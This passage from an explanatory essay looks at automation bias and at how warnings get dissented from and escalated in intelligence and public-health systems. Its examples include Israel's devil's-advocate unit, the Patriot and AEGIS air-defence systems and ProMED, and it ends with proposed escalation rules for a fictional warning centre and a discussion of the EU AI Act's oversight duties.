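Israel National News lists the six main causes that the Turgeman committee identified, and AI is not among them. *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (Israel Hayom, 2024) reports that one intelligence officer checked the SIM-card activations against an "indicators and warnings model", which it describes as a collection of anomalies that suggest the enemy's intentions when they appear together. The article doesn't say the model used AI. On the published evidence, October 2023 is a case of a mistaken shared assumption, not automation bias.

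That evidence is incomplete. Ynet reported that the committee gave five of the army's investigations its worst grade and found that the investigators often lacked expertise. The army also did not examine the political leadership. A bill to create a state commission of inquiry passed its preliminary reading 65 to 50 in November 2026, with three readings still to come (Benson, 2026, *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*).

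Some claims about warnings remain unconfirmed. The News article *Netanyahu blocking inquiry into Oct. 7 events, says former Israeli intelligence officer* (2026) cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Egypt's intelligence chief secretly visited Israel 11 days before the October 7 attack to warn of it. Egypt had not commented, and Prime Minister Netanyahu's office had denied an earlier claim of an Egyptian warning in 2023.

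### The devil's-advocate unit

After 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit's name, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite is more likely". According to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), experienced officers in the unit criticised the analysts' products and wrote papers on disasters that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and all major decision makers.

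Analysts could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions, but few did. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessments may already have included the analysts' views, and says that senior officers did not criticise those who wrote memos. He had recently headed the research division, so he was describing dissent against his own assessments, and junior analysts might have explained their silence differently.

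The unit had the direct route that V lacked, and its head used that route in September 2023. He wrote two widely distributed notes and gave two speeches at intelligence meetings challenging the belief that Hamas wanted quiet, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel was improving its relations with Saudi Arabia. This account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, when he had strong reason to emphasise his foresight, but an inquiry could easily check the dated notes.

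His warning reached the right people, but the assessment stayed the same. The wording may have been part of the problem, because "confrontation" could mean a few days of rocket fire, and a commander could not tell from it where to send troops. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had to send him a reasoned reply, either.

The unit's job of unsettling colleagues also strained its relations with them, according to a 2023 book by three Israeli intelligence specialists. According to *Intelligence Supervision*, INSS's review of the book, the specialists found that the unit's effectiveness depended largely on how much the director trusted its head. They also warned that a small unit could not keep up with the growing volume of data. Judith's centre would have the same difficulty if one critic had to challenge everything its software produced.

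### Assigned and authentic dissent

A person whose job is to disagree will often be wrong, because the majority is usually right. According to the Kohelet Policy Forum, some of the unit's first research suggested that Egypt was misleading Israel while still preparing for an attack. Egypt instead signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979.

Readers can also learn little from the mere fact that such a person objects. Suppose one assessment in 20 is badly wrong. If a critic objects to all of them, an objection leaves the chance of an error at 5%. If a colleague objects to half of the wrong assessments and a tenth of the right ones, her objection raises it to

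$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.21$$

The full-time critic may still have excellent arguments, but a busy reader has to study each one to find out, and may soon stop.

American intelligence officials made similar objections when the CIA's director, William Colby, proposed a devil's advocate after the 1973 war. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes the staff study that followed, which included interviews with current and former managers. Most of them opposed a formal system. Some thought that role-playing pushes people towards extreme positions, and one asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary view that the agency had no basis for accepting. According to the study, managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect.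 The proposal never led to a formal system. Managers have an interest in avoiding criticism, so their opposition alone is weak evidence against the idea.

Experiments lend some support to their doubts about role-playing. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) had 201 employees and managers make decisions in groups of three. In some groups everyone initially favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from seeking mainly information that supported their preference. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) likewise found that real dissenters stimulated more and better solutions than devil's advocates.

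These were short tasks among people with little to lose. In an agency, a real dissenter may have to work for years with the colleagues she contradicts, so she may keep quiet when a laboratory volunteer would speak up. If Judith's managers want real dissent, they could look for an analyst who already doubts the smuggling theory and give her a week to develop her case. If nobody doubts it, an assigned critic is probably still better than none.

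A red team, which plays the adversary, can test whether a plan would work. If one had tried out the Jericho Wall plan on a model of the border, it would have been harder to call the plan "imaginary". But people can set aside a red team's results too. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet at the start. The organisers understandably wanted to use the rest of an expensive exercise for its other purposes, so they refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, but the red team had already found the most important weakness.

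### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, and called them high-reliability organisations because they did dangerous work with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described their shared habits. Staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, stay close to front-line work and prepare to recover from mistakes. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

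In a well-known story from this research, a sailor on an aircraft carrier realised that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine, and reported it. Commanders diverted the airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched the deck, and the next day they praised him at a formal ceremony. He had caused the problem and his report was expensive, but everyone on board learned that they could stop flights by speaking up.

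At Judith's centre, one such habit would be to ask why a port had sent three notes instead of twenty. Another would be to wait to label the unlit boats "smuggling" until someone had explained why the fuel terminal had lost no fuel. The harbour pilot's opinion should count for more than her director's on whether fishermen would anchor there at night.

Much of the evidence for these habits comes from researchers who chose organisations with good records and described what they did, often without checking whether less safe organisations did the same. A good record may also be luck. Suppose a careful organisation has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 3% chance. After 20 years, about 82% of the careful organisations would have a clean record, but so would about 54% of the careless ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of close calls in the American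 nuclear weapons system, which had seemed very reliable from outside.

A carrier crew also finds out within minutes whether a plane has landed safely, but Judith may never learn whether the boats belonged to attackers, so she would get much less practice in telling which small failures matter.

### Two ways to run air defence

An organisation's rules can encourage or discourage reliance on the same kind of machine. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input.

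The Army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default, and critics said that their training relied on rote drills instead of judgment. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified allied aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In some of that year's incidents, a person confirmed the wrong identification while the system was in a semi-automatic mode. On AEGIS ships, the Navy assigned several sailors to identify each radar contact and warned them that the equipment could fail. Even so, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, rejected a correct identification in 1988.

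Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two organisations and conclude that organisational policy shapes automation bias but that neither organisation's approach removes the risk. The evidence that policy shapes the bias is thin, because they rely on a handful of accidents and give no figures for how many contacts each organisation handled correctly. The Navy manual they quote also dates from 1991, so it can't show what the crew of the Vincennes had learned three years earlier.

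The manual shows how scepticism about a machine can go wrong. A crew that distrusts its equipment still needs a default, and the manual's default favoured shooting. Sailors were to assume that a contact was an enemy if it failed to identify itself and time was short.

Warning centres also have defaults. If Judith has to justify a warning but can leave a port green without comment, her managers have in effect put the dashboard in automatic mode for green ports.

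### Disease reports from outside the system

ProMED, a public health service that began in 1994, lets people report disease outbreaks without depending on official data. Doctors, vets and other readers send in what they have seen or heard, and specialist moderators check the reports, add comments and publish them by e-mail and on a website. A report does not need a diagnosis, and "undiagnosed" often appears in ProMED's headlines. Judith's software would have to force such a case into one of its four categories.

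In February 2003, a reader asked on ProMED whether anyone knew about an epidemic in Guangzhou, China. An acquaintance had heard about it in an online chat room. The reader's post was one of the first public signs outside China of SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease.

On 30 December 2019, ProMED's deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, received an e-mail about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan and put a team to work on it. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that the automated service HealthMap sent an alert about half an hour before ProMED published its report, but rated the seriousness at three out of five. ProMED's team gave more detail and a better idea of why the cases mattered.

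The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which scans news and other public material and sorts it for analysts. The system picked up the ProMED report on 31 December. WHO asked China for information the next day, and Chinese officials provided some on 3 January. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement between countries, allow WHO to follow up unofficial reports like this one and require the country concerned to send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. This can't guarantee a full or honest answer, but it means an outsider's report can reach officials who have to respond.

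These successes are well known partly because the outbreaks became famous. ProMED's record would look less impressive beside a complete list of the rumours that came to nothing, most of which have been forgotten. The channel is also fragile, and in 2023 many of its moderators stopped work in a dispute over funding. WHO's software had picked up the Wuhan cluster from ProMED, so a manager who treated the two as separate confirmations would have counted the same evidence twice.

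Judith's centre could give harbour pilots, customs officers and fishing cooperatives a telephone number. Whoever answers would need to understand the dialect, and the reports would need to go onto a short, separate list that bypasses the filter and the ranking.

### Rules for escalating a warning

V, the devil's advocate and Finkelman all got a warning to somebody, and the Wuhan report shows that a duty to reply can help an outsider. The rules proposed below for Judith's centre draw on all these cases. Nobody has tested them as a set, and the time limits are rough guesses.

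| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may escalate? | Any analyst, on her own behalf or for an outside contact, whatever the dashboard's score |
| What does a warning contain? | What the person saw, where, how soon it could matter, and one action she wants |
| Who must answer? | A named duty officer who did not write the current assessment |
| By when? | Within 30 minutes if the danger could arrive within a day, otherwise by the end of the next working day; if no answer comes, the warning goes to the officer's superior |
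| What counts as an answer? | The action, or a written reason for refusing it and the evidence that would change the officer's mind |
| What happens in the meantime? | The cheapest useful precaution, such as a call to the harbour master |
| What happens at a handover? | The new officer reads and signs the list of open warnings |
| Who reviews rejected warnings? | An analyst from another team, every month, and at once after three rejections about the same port |

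Judith would write that a pilot has seen the unlit boats anchor near the fuel terminal every night, and that she wants a patrol to check them this evening. The duty officer could refuse because the patrol boat is under repair, or because fishermen have used that anchorage for years. But he could not cite the score of 12 as a reason, because the software had discarded the pilot's note.

The work is manageable if people use the rules sparingly. Suppose the centre receives 25 warnings a month and the officer spends 20 minutes on each, or a little over eight hours. If he rejects 20 of them and they fall randomly across the twelve ports, about three ports a month will have three or more rejections by chance. A second reader can easily review those. Clusters of rejections are worth reviewing because the warnings may together show something that none of them shows alone, like the five weak reports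 that the filter discarded one by one.

Some analysts will escalate too much. If Judith sends a warning about every amber port, her warnings carry as little information as those of a critic who objects to everything. Punishing false alarms would stop this, but it would also silence the next V. The centre could instead show each analyst how many warnings she has sent and what came of them, and let her adjust.

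A shared assumption is harder to overcome. Suppose each of three officers would reject a correct warning 90% of the time. If they judge independently, all three will reject it in 73% of cases. If they all reason from the same theory, all three could reject it in close to 90% of cases, and the extra officers add almost nothing. The reviewer should therefore come from a team with no stake in the smuggling theory, perhaps from another agency.

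Hindsight can also distort the monthly review, because a rejection may have been reasonable even if an attack followed, or careless even if none did. The reviewer should judge the officer's reason before learning the outcome, using only the information the officer had at the time.

### Legal and professional duties

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American intelligence analysts, already requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. These duties apply to dashboard summaries too. An analyst who copied "men are seeking a boat in the south" without mentioning the fisherman and his cousin would fall short, even if a model had written the sentence. An ombudsman hears analysts' complaints about breaches of the standards. This gives some protection to an analyst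 whose managers distort her work, but the process is too slow for a warning about something that may happen tonight.

Directive 505 deals mainly with how the same agencies govern AI, so Directive 203 is the more useful guide to an analyst's duties to her readers.

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and disregard or override that output. Awareness alone may not help much, since the warning in the hiring-dashboard experiment did not significantly improve people's choices.

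These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as certain ones in policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If Judith's centre were in the EU and used its dashboard only to protect national security, Article 14 would not apply, and her managers would have to adopt a rule on unanswered warnings themselves. A police force that used the same software to investigate smugglers could come under the Act.
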